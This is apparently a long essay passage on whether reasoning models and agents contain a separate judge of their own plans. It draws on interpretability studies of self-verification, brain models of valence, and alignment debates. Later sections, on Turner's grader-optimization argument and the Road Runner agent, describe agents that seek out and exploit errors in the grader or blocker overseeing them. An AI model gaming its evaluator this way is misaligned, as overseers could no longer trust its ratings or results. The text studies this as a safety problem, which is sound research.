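To test whether the model vetoes steps or only ranks them, researchers could offer it only wrong steps and see whether it still continues from one.

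## A reasoning model that checks its own answers

Proposals and approvals are easier to count separately if a model writes both down. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model that does this, then looked inside it for the parts that produce the approvals (*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*).

### A model that marks its own attempts

The model's task is CountDown, a number puzzle. The model gets three or four numbers and a target, and has to reach the target with basic arithmetic, using each number only once.

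The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with the reinforcement-learning recipe of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Such training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which is often a drawback but helped here because the trained model wrote every attempt in the same form. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it rejected four combinations. The fourth came to 74, and the model wrote "(not 28)" after it. It then multiplied 40 by 14, divided by 20 to get 28, and wrote "(this works)".

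The model expresses each verdict in a single token after the opening bracket. It writes either "this" and then gives its answer, or "not" and then tries something else. The researchers therefore knew exactly where in the text to look for a component that approves or rejects answers.

### Tracing the verdict back to the target

They first trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the verdict, using 327,680 examples. They took the activations just before the model wrote the bracket, so the next token was the same whatever the verdict. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate.

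The researchers then used the probes to search the *feed-forward blocks*, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. The output of such a block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are part of the trained weights, and the activations m depend on the input. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to its "not solved" direction. These make up 0.9% of all such vectors in the model. Many of those in the later layers make recognisable words more likely. One "solved" vector promotes "correctly" and "accurately", and one "not solved" vector promotes words for "failed" and "not enough".

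Setting the "solved" vectors to zero weakened the approval but did not prevent it. The probability of "this" after a correct attempt fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (different parts of the paper give different figures), but "this" remained the most likely token.

*Attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, mattered more. To check an answer, the model has to compare it with the target in the question, so Lee and colleagues looked for heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just written a correct result. They found 33 out of the model's 576, mostly in the first half of the network. They call these *previous-token heads* because each attends from a number to an earlier occurrence of the same number.

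To connect the two findings, the researchers used the weights to score how strongly each of the 33 heads would activate the "solved" vectors. They then switched off the heads one by one, starting with the highest score, until the model no longer approved its correct answers. This took only three heads, all in layer 17. Without them, the activations of most of the top "solved" vectors dropped to around zero or below.

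### Switching off three heads

The main test used 300 problems for which the model had found a correct solution and approved it. The model wrote 100 tokens for each problem, and the researchers switched off the chosen heads or vectors whenever it was about to give a verdict. They counted a run as a success if the model found a correct solution but failed to approve it, and as a partial success if it marked a correct attempt as wrong but still gave it as the answer.

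Lee and colleagues describe the success rate as near perfect, both with all 33 heads off and with only three off. For comparison, they switched off five random sets of 33 heads and five random sets of 3, and averaged the results for each size. They chart the rates for the chosen and random sets but don't state the percentages.

With the three heads off, the model kept searching after reaching the correct answer. In one example, the numbers were 11, 5 and 68 and the target was 62. The model calculated that 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 but marked this as "not 62". It tried and rejected the same combination again, then went on to others.

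Switching off random sets of three heads controls for the effect of losing any three heads, but only about one in six such sets would include any of the 33 previous-token heads. Switching off three of the other previous-token heads would be a stricter test of whether these three are special.

Switching off the "solved" vectors alone worked less well than switching off the "solved" and "not solved" vectors together, because the inactive "not solved" vectors also help the model approve a correct answer. Inactive units in this network output small negative numbers instead of zero, so a vector that promotes "incorrect" pushes slightly towards "correct" when its activation is, for example, −0.2.

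### Why this comes close to an approval component

Removing the heads blocks every answer, because the model rejects answers by default and needs an approval signal to stop. In the invented example from the section on testing, removing the judge instead released the bad actions it had been blocking.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that signal. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the model approves correct attempts with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If attempts are independent and the model continues until it approves one, then:

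chance that the approved answer is correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

average number of attempts = 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.2, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the approved answer is correct about 83% of the time, after an average of 4.3 attempts. If a and b are equal, checking doesn't help, and the answer is correct only 20% of the time. If both fall to zero, the model never stops. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that checking guarantees an improvement as long as its errors are suitably bounded.

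The check also rejects attempts when nothing better is available, which a ranking can't do. Given the numbers 30, 90, 27 and 19 and a target of 74, the model made five attempts that came to 52 or 106, and rejected all of them. Refusal in chat models is a more familiar trained veto. Lee and colleagues list it among the behaviours that researchers have linked to simple directions in a model's activations.

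There is some evidence that the verdict can also be changed in the other direction. When the researchers added the probe's "solved" direction to the activations in layers 24 to 36, the model accepted 52 as the answer to a puzzle with a target of 46. In another puzzle, it accepted a wrong result but then reversed that verdict and kept searching. These are a few chosen examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often such steering works.

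### What the three heads do and don't do

The three heads may only pass information to another part of the network that judges the answer. Without the heads, the later layers may not be able to tell that the result matches the target. The model could then default to "not", which is correct for most attempts. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found a necessary part of the check and leave open how much more it involves.

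The check only compares the result the model has written with a target in the question, so it doesn't catch arithmetic mistakes. In the puzzle with a target of 46, the numbers were 3, 87 and 38, and the model's first attempt without steering was 87 − 38 − 3. This was correct, but the model calculated it as 113 and rejected it. Many reasoning tasks have no stated target, and the researchers can only speculate about how a model would check its answers there.

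It is also unclear how separate the check is from the search. The researchers switched off the heads only when a verdict was due, after the model had written its attempt. This kept damaged attempts from confusing the result, but it didn't test whether the same heads also help the model choose what to try. They might, since the target is useful for choosing attempts too. Switching the heads off throughout and checking whether the model still made the same attempts in the same order would help settle this.

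Switching off other groups of heads can also disable the check. Depending on how the researchers ranked the 33 heads, they had to switch off 3, 8, 12, 15 or 17 of them to prevent approval every time, counting partial successes. The number three therefore depends on the search method, and the results do not show that the whole check is in three heads. One head in layer 17 appears in every group the researchers list.

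Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the check rather than created it. When the researchers gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five solved puzzles as examples, it could do the task in the same format. Switching off the 33 heads still disabled the check nearly every time, counting partial successes, but switching off only the three was less effective. The value neurons described in the previous section also seem to have existed before reinforcement learning.

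The check was much harder to disable in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model that learned from R1's written reasoning. Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and even then most successes were only partial, meaning that the model marked a correct attempt as wrong but then noticed that it reached the target and accepted it. Switching off a smaller set of heads, chosen by the 10% attention threshold, succeeded fully in 0.4% of cases and partially in another 25%. The larger model evidently has other ways to check an answer.

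### Do larger models know when they are right?

Larger models often reach an answer, write "wait" and continue, without judging the answer in a fixed format. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal states of six such models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, reveal if an intermediate answer is correct.

They split each model's reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and another language model extracted the answer from each part and marked it as right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the mark from the last layer's activations at the end of that part. A linear probe was often sufficient. These are the AUCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where 0.5 is guessing:

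| Probe trained on | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Harder competition maths (AIME) | Logic (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes clearly detect something about correctness, though less in logic problems, and those trained on maths transferred poorly to logic. Meta's researchers found a similar limit with a different method for detecting reasoning errors, according to VentureBeat's *Meta researchers open the LLM black box to repair flawed AI reasoning*. Their detector did not work well when it was trained on one kind of task and used on another.

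Zhang and colleagues also report that a probe can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part and 79% at best. Always predicting "correct" might do about as well, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct. The AUCs are better evidence, since a probe can't raise its AUC by always giving the same answer.

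To find out whether the model fully uses this information, the researchers had a program end the reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer a high enough probability of being correct, and return that answer.

| Stopping rule, R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops by itself | 88.6% | – |
| The probe gives at least 90% | 88.6% | 19% |
| The probe gives at least 85% | 88.2% | about 24% |

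The probe can thus approve an answer earlier than the model does, with little or no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for a lower-threshold version of the probe at a similar length. The model therefore holds information that would let it stop sooner, but these results don't show that it ignores this information entirely. It may use the information and still continue because its training didn't penalize extra checking enough.

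The extra checking rarely changes the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that reasoning models produce after their first candidate answer, and reports that over 90% of them confirm the previous answer, whether right or wrong. The accuracy of the final answer closely follows that of the first. A perfect judge would also confirm 90% of answers if 90% were right, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault by itself. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would want from a useful check.

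### Does changing the signal change the answer?

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studied two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which they solve about 95% of the time. When the researchers corrected mistaken checks in the models' written reasoning or corrupted correct ones, the accuracy of the final solutions changed, which is good evidence that written checks influence the outcome. The researchers also found a small set of *experts*, subnetworks that the model activates only for some tokens, that strongly affect whether it checks its work. However, an expert that starts a check isn't necessarily the part that decides whether the answer passes.

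The same caution applies to how the model stops reasoning. *The Halt Vector* (2026) identifies a direction in layer 18 of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that shortens the model's reasoning when added to the activations. A stopping mechanism fitted on 24 problems shortened the reasoning by about 24% on five new benchmarks without losing accuracy. The paper treats *how* to make the model stop and *when* it should stop as separate problems. A direction that solves only the first could stop the model at a wrong answer as easily as at a right one.

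In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether pushing a model towards "correct" makes it reason better. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to imitate a search program on a harder version of CountDown, where the model can write "BACK" to return to an earlier state.

As with pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban, a step in this task can make the target unreachable, because it can use up numbers that the model still needs. In a smaller puzzle with 2, 3 and 10 and a target of 32, adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which can't produce 32, so the model would have to go back. If it multiplied 3 by 10 instead, it would only need to add 2. The researchers labelled every state by whether the target was still reachable, and trained probes to predict both this and whether the final answer would be correct. By the end of the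 reasoning, the AUC for predicting whether the final answer would be correct was about 0.94.

Steering along these directions did not reliably help. In tests of the attention heads on 256 problems, no version corrected more than 5 answers, and the versions that corrected 5 also spoiled 3 or 4 correct ones. Steering all 22 available heads with the probe's direction corrected 3 answers and spoiled 7. Even a direction that the researchers optimised to make correct answers more likely gave no consistent benefit.

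Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model went back but didn't consistently improve its reasoning. This is weaker evidence against a judge than it may appear. If the direction carried approval, adding it in every state should make the model more willing to continue from bad states as well as good ones, which wouldn't improve its answers. A better test would count how often steering stops the model from going back when it has reached a dead end.

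### The four tests

| What researchers found or built | Rates candidate answers | Separable from the proposer | Used at decision time | Can block an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown check | Yes, by whether they match the target | Partly, at the moment of the verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Correctness signals in larger models | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, and not fully | No evidence |
| Probe that stops the reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an outside program | Only until the model stops by itself |
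| Directions in the 3-million-parameter model | Yes | Unknown | No consistent benefit from steering | No evidence |

Of the learned mechanisms examined so far, the CountDown check comes closest to passing all four tests. It detects when a finished answer equals 28, which nearly guarantees the accuracy reward, but it doesn't estimate the future reward from an unfinished attempt. A similar check could recognise a solved Sokoban board, but it wouldn't stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner.

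## Whether capable agents need an inner assessor: the argument from the brain

The CountDown model's check works on finished answers. People can also reject a plan before they start it. For example, someone who thinks of pushing the box into the corner will usually drop the idea. Some researchers therefore think that the brain has a part that evaluates ideas as they come up, and that a capable artificial agent would benefit from one too.

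### How Byrnes thinks the brain chooses

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, proposes that a single brain signal, which he calls *valence*, determines whether someone who thinks "I could open the window right now" gets up and opens it or thinks "nah" and leaves it closed. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and can lead to action. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and produces another, partly at random.

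In his model, three parts of the brain produce the thought and its valence:

| Part | Rough location | What it does | Learned or innate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought generator | Cortex | Produces one thought at a time, such as a plan, a memory or a tune | Learned |
| Thought assessors | Striatum and related areas | Predict what the thought will lead to | Learned |
| Steering subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Combines these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger, and sets the valence | Mostly innate |

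The thought generator is roughly an actor combined with a model of the world. The assessors, of which there may be hundreds or thousands, include a critic. Byrnes presents this as his own view, not as a consensus in neuroscience.

Suppose the person is sitting in a stuffy room. The thought generator produces the thought of opening the window, which the person knows is there. Each assessor then makes one prediction from that thought. With invented numbers, three assessors might predict cooler skin at 0.8, loud noise at 0.3 and physical effort at 0.2, and another might estimate the valence itself at +0.4.

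Byrnes calls this set of predictions a scorecard. The steering subsystem needs it because genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent windows in a particular brain, so innate circuits can't interpret the thought directly. But they can use the output of the "cooler skin" assessor, which means the same thing whatever the thought is about.

The steering subsystem can accept the guess of +0.4 or override it. If it accepts the guess, the thought grows stronger, the brain issues the commands to stand up, and thoughts about reaching the handle follow. But if the person is already shivering, the steering subsystem might override the guess and set the valence to −0.5. The thought of the window then disappears, and the next might be about fetching a sweater.

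The brain also learns from the result. If opening the window lets in traffic noise, the noise assessor will predict more noise the next time the thought of opening it comes up, and the thought's estimated valence will fall. Over time, the thought generator learns to produce fewer thoughts that receive negative valence.

Valence is different from pleasure. Walking upstairs for a sweater may be unpleasant, but the thought of doing it can have positive valence because it includes being warm afterwards. The same action can also have a different valence depending on how a person thinks of it. "I'll keep my New Year's resolution by going to the gym" may be appealing even when "I'll go to the loud, smelly gym" isn't.

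### Is this a veto?

In theory, the model nearly passes all four tests for a judging component. The valence depends on how good the thought seems, the brain uses it when choosing, and a negative valence removes the thought. The steering subsystem is also in a different part of the brain from the thought generator.

The blocking test is less clear than it looks. In Byrnes's example, a fish is swimming left towards its cave when it notices a path to a reef on the right. The fish thinks of the reef, and if that thought is worse than the old plan, the old plan returns. Valence seems to rank the two thoughts here rather than veto one of them.

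The assessors are also only partly separate from the thought generator. They can use any of its activity to make their predictions, and the thought generator learns from the valence. Byrnes warns against picturing the learned and innate parts as two competing agents, and compares them to interlocking gears in one machine.

The model is hard to test by watching what people do. Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does a dreaded chore, some part of the thought must have been motivating, even if it was only the idea of getting it over with, so no choice could count against the model. But evidence could refute the claim that the brain contains one signal that can keep or discard thoughts, and Byrnes accepts that someone could dispute this.

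He also proposes that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something like depression, and raising it would produce something like mania. These are hypotheses, but they at least concern what would happen if the signal changed.

### Actor and critic in the brain

The neuroscience behind the model is older. As the title of Barto's *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* suggests, researchers have long compared actor-critic agents with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. In the usual version, the striatum helps select actions, and neurons that release dopamine send it a training signal. This signal resembles the prediction error that trains a critic:

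δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Seth Herd, who built computer models of brain systems for many years, describes a typical experiment. A red light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. As the mouse learns the pattern, the dopamine response to the light grows and the response to the food disappears.

This follows from the formula. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the mouse can't predict when the light will come on, and future rewards aren't discounted. Once the mouse has learned that food always follows the light, V rises from 0 to 1 when the light appears, so δ is 1. When the food arrives, δ is 1 − 1 = 0. If food follows only half the time, the light raises V to 0.5, so δ is 0.5 when the light appears and 0.5 again if the food comes. Herd reports that measured responses roughly follow this pattern.

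The match isn't exact. The size of the response depends on what the animal has received recently. Four pellets produce a large response if four is the most the animal has ever had in the experiment, but one only about 40% as large if it has sometimes had ten. Some dopamine neurons also respond to punishment.

Brain imaging gives some support for separate evaluative and action systems. In 2004, John O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people while they chose between pictures that led to juice with different probabilities. In a matched task, a computer made the choices. Activity in the lower part of the striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks, but activity in part of the upper striatum did so only when people chose for themselves. One would expect this pattern if the lower region worked as a critic and the upper one as an actor.

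But a critic that only trains an actor would produce the same signal, so these results don't show that either area approves choices.

Lesion studies provide causal evidence. In 2008, Peter Rudebeck and colleagues compared monkeys with damage to one of two areas at the front of the brain. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex impaired the monkeys' ability to use past rewards to choose between two movements, but not between two objects. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had the opposite effect. Because each group was impaired on only one task, and the tasks differed, a general impairment can't explain the results.

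The experiment suggests that the brain evaluates movements and objects in partly different places. That doesn't fit well with a single assessor, though both areas could feed into one later signal. The experiment measured only the monkeys' final choices, so it can't show whether they lost a mechanism for vetoing actions. Many ablations in trained networks have the same limitation.

An experiment on rats fits Byrnes's idea of an innate override well. The rats learned that a lever signalled an intensely salty liquid, and they avoided it. The experimenters then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The rats approached the lever straight away, before tasting salt in this condition, even though their earlier experience could have taught them only that the lever was bad. Byrnes proposes that an assessor predicted the taste of salt, and that the steering subsystem combined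 this prediction with the body's need for salt and overrode the learned guess. A learner that recalculates value from a predicted taste and a current need could do the same, so the result doesn't require the exact division of parts that Byrnes describes.

Recordings from rats also suggest that animals consider options one after another. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus represented first one path and then the other. This looks like the activity of a component that proposes actions, but the recordings don't show what accepts or rejects each path.

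The brain's closest thing to a veto may be in its circuits for movement. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how each region of a lamprey's equivalent of the cortex connects to the striatum in a loop that controls one kind of behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey. The loop blocks the behaviour by default and releases it only when the signal from that region is strong enough. This resembles the CountDown model, which rejects its answers unless an approval signal arrives. But a strong signal for fleeing may simply mean that a predator is near, so the gate could work without evaluating anything.

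Researchers disagree about which part of the brain to call the critic. Byrnes places the learned critic in the striatum, while Herd treats the basal ganglia as the actor and assigns the critic's role to the amygdala and related areas that control dopamine. Herd thinks this is only a difference in terminology, but it could matter for the separability test, because disabling the striatum would remove a judge on Byrnes's account and a proposer on Herd's. Finding activity that correlates with value won't settle which role the striatum plays, as the dispute over action-value neurons showed.

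### Choice without a separate valuation stage

Gaurav Suri, James Gross and James McClelland proposed a rival account in *Value-Based Decision Making* (2020), in which a choice emerges from many simple units that excite and inhibit one another until the network settles. They reject the common assumption that the brain first perceives the options, then works out their values, then selects an action.

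In the window example, suppose there is one unit each for "stuffy air", "comfortable chair", "open the window" and "stay seated". The stuffy air excites "open the window", the chair excites "stay seated", and the two actions inhibit each other. The connections run in both directions, so as "open the window" gains strength, it also makes the unit for stuffy air more active. The air now seems stuffier, which excites "open the window" further, so a small initial difference between the two actions can grow until one wins.

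In this network, the same activity represents the situation, favours an action and helps to choose it, so no unit holds the value of opening the window and passes it to a separate selector. Similarly, the Sokoban network's path channels both hold a route and determine whether it is kept. If the brain works this way throughout, people choose sensibly much of the time without a judging component in the sense used here.

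Suri and colleagues point out that many influences on choice have little to do with expected reward, such as the context in which people encounter the options, and that later stages of a decision can influence earlier ones. These effects are hard to explain if perceiving, valuing and acting happen in a strict sequence.

Byrnes's model can account for much of this evidence. In his model, valence belongs to thoughts, so describing the gym differently produces a different thought with a different valence. Valence also returns to the thought generator as a kind of sensation, so evaluation can affect what the person thinks next. A simulation that reproduces human choices without a valuation stage shows that those choices don't require one, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks one.

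An intervention would be more informative. If changing one signal made people act on thoughts they would otherwise drop, without changing which thoughts came up or their order, that would favour Byrnes's account. If the interacting network is the better model, changing the units that favour an action should also change what the person notices and considers.

### Why an open-ended planner might need an assessor

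The argument that capable agents need an assessor begins with the premise that an agent that can combine ideas freely will come up with plans it has never tried. The agent has no record of the rewards these plans bring, so it can't choose among them by habit. It has to predict their consequences and use the prediction to decide whether to continue.

Byrnes argues that the brain has to consider plans one at a time. The thought "I'll go to the café" is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and "I'll go to the gym" is a different pattern in many of the same neurons, so the brain can't hold both at once. A signal that can keep or discard the current thought lets the brain compare any two plans in this way, however little they have in common.

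According to Herd, an assessor is also useful for long plans, because people seldom imagine a plan all the way to its final reward. Like a chess player, they look a few steps ahead and estimate how promising the result is. The same estimate can help them choose intermediate goals, such as writing one function of a large program.

These are good reasons for an agent to evaluate its plans, but they don't show that a separate part has to do it. The Sokoban network uses the same connections to build routes and to drop bad ones. A strong chess policy can choose good moves in positions it has never encountered, with one evaluation per move and no search. Chess and Sokoban are narrow, and a planner with no fixed list of actions may need a separate assessor, but the argument so far only makes that plausible.

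One of Byrnes's reasons for the separation applies to brains but not to ordinary neural networks. The scorecard exists because innate circuits have to evaluate thoughts whose representations the genes can't foresee, and evolution may have had to separate the parts for that reason. In an artificial network, gradient-based training can adjust every weight directly, so no fixed set of circuits has to interpret what the rest has learned.

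Herd also distinguishes three ways in which a system can direct itself towards goals. In the first, a critic only trains habits, such as opening the fridge in passing. In the second, the critic also evaluates predicted outcomes at the moment of choice, as in tree search. In the third, the system sets itself an explicit goal, such as buying a snack, and plans backwards from it. Herd sees no sharp limit to what the first kind of training can produce, and accepts that a network might learn to imitate the other two without any part designed for them. If so, a capable agent could have an assessor that nobody designed, or could do the same work without one.

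### Herd's proposal to align the critic

If an agent did have such an assessor, it might be a convenient place to set the agent's goals. Herd proposes concentrating on the critic, the part that estimates value, because it should be easier to understand than every habit and representation in the rest of the agent.

Herd credits this procedure largely to an earlier plan by Byrnes. The designers first get the agent to think about something they want it to value, such as human flourishing. Then they increase the weights from the relevant units to the critic while those units are active. From then on, the critic should give a high value to plans that the agent expects to lead to human flourishing.

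A simplified critic shows what could go wrong. Suppose it adds up its active inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1. The idea of flourishing activates inputs A and B, and the idea of a brochure about flourishing activates B and C, so both ideas start with a value of 0.2. If the designers raise the weights on A and B to 5, the value of flourishing rises to 10, but the value of the brochure also rises, to 5.1. An agent that could print brochures far more easily than it could help people might then spend its time printing.

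Herd doesn't claim that the procedure would solve the whole problem. The designers would still have to find or evoke the right representations and decide what they want the agent to value. They would also have to worry that the agent's values might change as it kept learning.

The proposal also depends on how the agent uses its critic. If the critic only trains the actor, editing the critic would not change the agent's decisions until the agent trained again. If the agent also uses the critic to choose between predicted outcomes, the edit could change its decisions immediately.

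### Where a dislike of heroin is stored

A commenter on Herd's proposal objected that not all human values are in the critic. Most people don't want to take heroin, even though it would produce a very strong response in their reward systems. The commenter argued that the reward circuits alone would assign heroin a high value, and that the aversion is in the actor, which learned it over a lifetime from the critic's responses to other things.

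Herd agreed that the actor controls much of human behaviour, but answered that it does so because the critic trained it. He also thinks the critic takes part directly when people consider consequences, by supplying the value of each one. For example, heroin may appeal to someone who thinks only of the high, but the total value will be strongly negative if they also picture withdrawal and years of stealing to pay for the drug.

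The commenter and Herd are partly talking about different things. The commenter means the response heroin would cause if the person took it, while Herd means the learned evaluation of a predicted future, and one can be high while the other is low. The objection still matters for Herd's proposal because some avoidance may be habit. If an agent has learned never to consider an action, raising that action's value in the critic may have no effect, since the actor will never propose it.

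Researchers could test this in an artificial agent by changing the critic's value for an avoided action and stopping all further learning. If the agent still avoided the action, they could insert it as a candidate. If the agent then accepted it, the avoidance would have come from the proposer, but if the agent still rejected it, the choice would have some other basis.

Another commenter worried that a critic able to value any abstract idea would be too easy to satisfy. If the idea of freedom is rewarding in itself, a person could daydream about freedom and never pursue it. The commenter thinks human values need a firm basis in survival and social motives. Herd replied that reality corrects such mistakes. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will still be hungry in the evening, so the critic can learn that imagining a meal doesn't lead to one. This answer works best where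 the real reward arrives soon and is hard to fake.

### Turner's case against optimising for a grade

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection to some designs with a separate judge. In these designs, an actor proposes plans, a *grader* rates them, and the actor's goal is to find plans with the highest possible ratings. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*.

Suppose the designers want diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If training works as intended, the actor aims for a high estimate. It will propose making diamonds if that plan gets the highest estimate. But if another plan would get a higher one by exploiting an error in the grader, the actor will prefer that plan, even if it produces no diamonds.

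The risk grows with the number of plans the actor considers. Suppose the best honest plan is rated 100, and one plan in a million contains a trick that raises its rating to 1,000. An actor that picks the highest-rated of three random plans will come across a trick about three times in a million. If it picks from ten million, it will almost certainly find one. An actor that understands the grader could look for the trick directly and find it much sooner.

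Van Hasselt's roulette player made a milder form of this mistake by taking the maximum of many inaccurate estimates. The problem is worse with Turner's actor because it searches for errors. He compares the design to a toaster with a small refrigerator built in, since the actor works to fool the grader and the grader works to avoid being fooled. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter.

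Turner objects to grader-optimizers, which are agents that aim for a high rating, and not to every agent that rates its plans. A person who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds best isn't a grader-optimizer, because they want a good afternoon and not a high rating. Turner also doesn't object to rewarding an agent during training when it picks up a diamond, because the reward changes the agent without necessarily becoming its goal. He expects the problem with grader-optimizers to be manageable when there are only a few possible actions.

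### Values that steer planning from within

Turner contrasts two imaginary children. The first cares above all about doing what his mother would *evaluate* as hard work. If he becomes clever enough, he will look for ways to fool her, or his own model of her. The second child cares about working hard. He may misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such mistakes, because they would keep him from working hard.

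In this picture, values are learned influences on decisions, which Turner calls *shards*. A shard for sweets might consist of thousands of small rules. One could set the goal of getting sweets when the person is hungry and knows some are nearby. Another could make the person's mouth water at the word "sweets". Removing one rule wouldn't stop the person from liking sweets, so Turner argues that values, unlike a grader under attack, don't have to be perfect.

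An agent's values also affect what it thinks about next. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds predicts that a line of thought would trick it into overestimating how many diamonds a plan will make. It has a reason to stop, because it expects to end up with fewer real diamonds if it continues. A grader-optimizer would have a reason to continue, because the overestimate would raise its grader's evaluation of the plan.

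Turner sketched a program for such an agent. It starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. A diamond shard estimates how many diamonds would result, and the program adopts the first change that raises the estimate. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, and then carries out the plan.

This sketch contains what looks very much like a judging component. The diamond shard rates candidate plans, runs separately from the part that generates them, and affects the decision. It compares each change with the current plan, so it ranks more than it vetoes. Turner's alternative therefore keeps an assessor in the agent but changes the planner's goal.

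### Is the alternative safer?

Byrnes made a similar point in comments on Turner's argument. He distinguished an agent whose algorithm includes a grader from an agent whose *goal* is to get a high output from that grader. In his view, people are the first kind almost by definition, since valence is their grader. Only a hedonist, whose plans aim at producing positive valence, is also the second kind. Turner replied that he had no objection to an agent that merely contains a grader, and later attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

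Byrnes also questioned whether giving the agent its own values removes the conflict. A programmer who wants diamonds may train an agent that values something slightly different, which the agent understands as diamonds. The agent would see an unusual way of making them as a clever idea, but the programmer would see it as exploiting an error. The conflict remains, but it is between the programmer and the agent rather than between two parts of the agent.

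Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how the second child gets the right values. Training might instead produce a child who values *challenging* work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if the designers once reward an agent for showing them a picture of diamonds because they mistake it for real diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures. To prevent this, the designers need to evaluate the agent's behaviour accurately during training, which is much the same problem as building a good grader.

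Turner's supporters answered that the grader design requires designers to make the actor care about the grader's ratings and to make the grader impossible to fool. With direct values, they only have to make the agent care about diamonds. Shah replied that both designs depend on the harder task of judging the agent's plans and reasoning correctly, and that designers who could do this well enough to instil the right values would have most of what they needed for a reliable grader.

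He admitted that this argument was loose. Designers might get acceptable values with a method that solves 80% of the evaluation problem, while a grader under constant attack might need more than 99%. If so, Turner's design would have a real advantage. Neither side offered measurements that could establish these percentages.

Shah also thought that a good grader could be harder to exploit than Turner assumed. It could check the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that involved searching for the grader's errors. It could also block large increases in the actor's capability unless the grader improved too. Shah pointed out that an agent with its own values would need similar precautions before changing itself. One commenter, who had defended Turner's design at length, concluded that it was more promising on balance but not obviously so. Shah considered the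 matter unclear.

### What evidence could settle

These arguments mix a prediction about what trained agents will contain with a recommendation about what to build. The brain is relevant to the prediction mainly as an example of a capable planner that, if Byrnes is right, has a fairly separate assessor. But the brain evolved, and evolution had to work through a limited set of genes. Suri and colleagues also dispute whether the brain has such an assessor. Probing, ablating and patching trained networks gives better evidence about what they contain, especially if researchers study agents that make long plans in varied settings.

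The recommendation depends more on how judges behave under optimization pressure. The Road Runner agent learned to exploit a gap in its Blocker even though a high rating wasn't its goal, so designers have a reason for caution whether or not Turner's account of motivation is right. But the guided search with the dopamine probe suggests that an imperfect judge can help when it chooses among only a few candidates.

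Researchers could look for the point at which this changes by freezing a grader, letting agents search through 4, 400 or 40,000 plans, and comparing the ratings with the real results. If the ratings kept rising while the results got worse, the search would be finding the grader's errors. Researchers could then repeat the test with agents trained in Turner's way, using the same amount of human feedback, to see whether those agents avoid the decline or make different mistakes.
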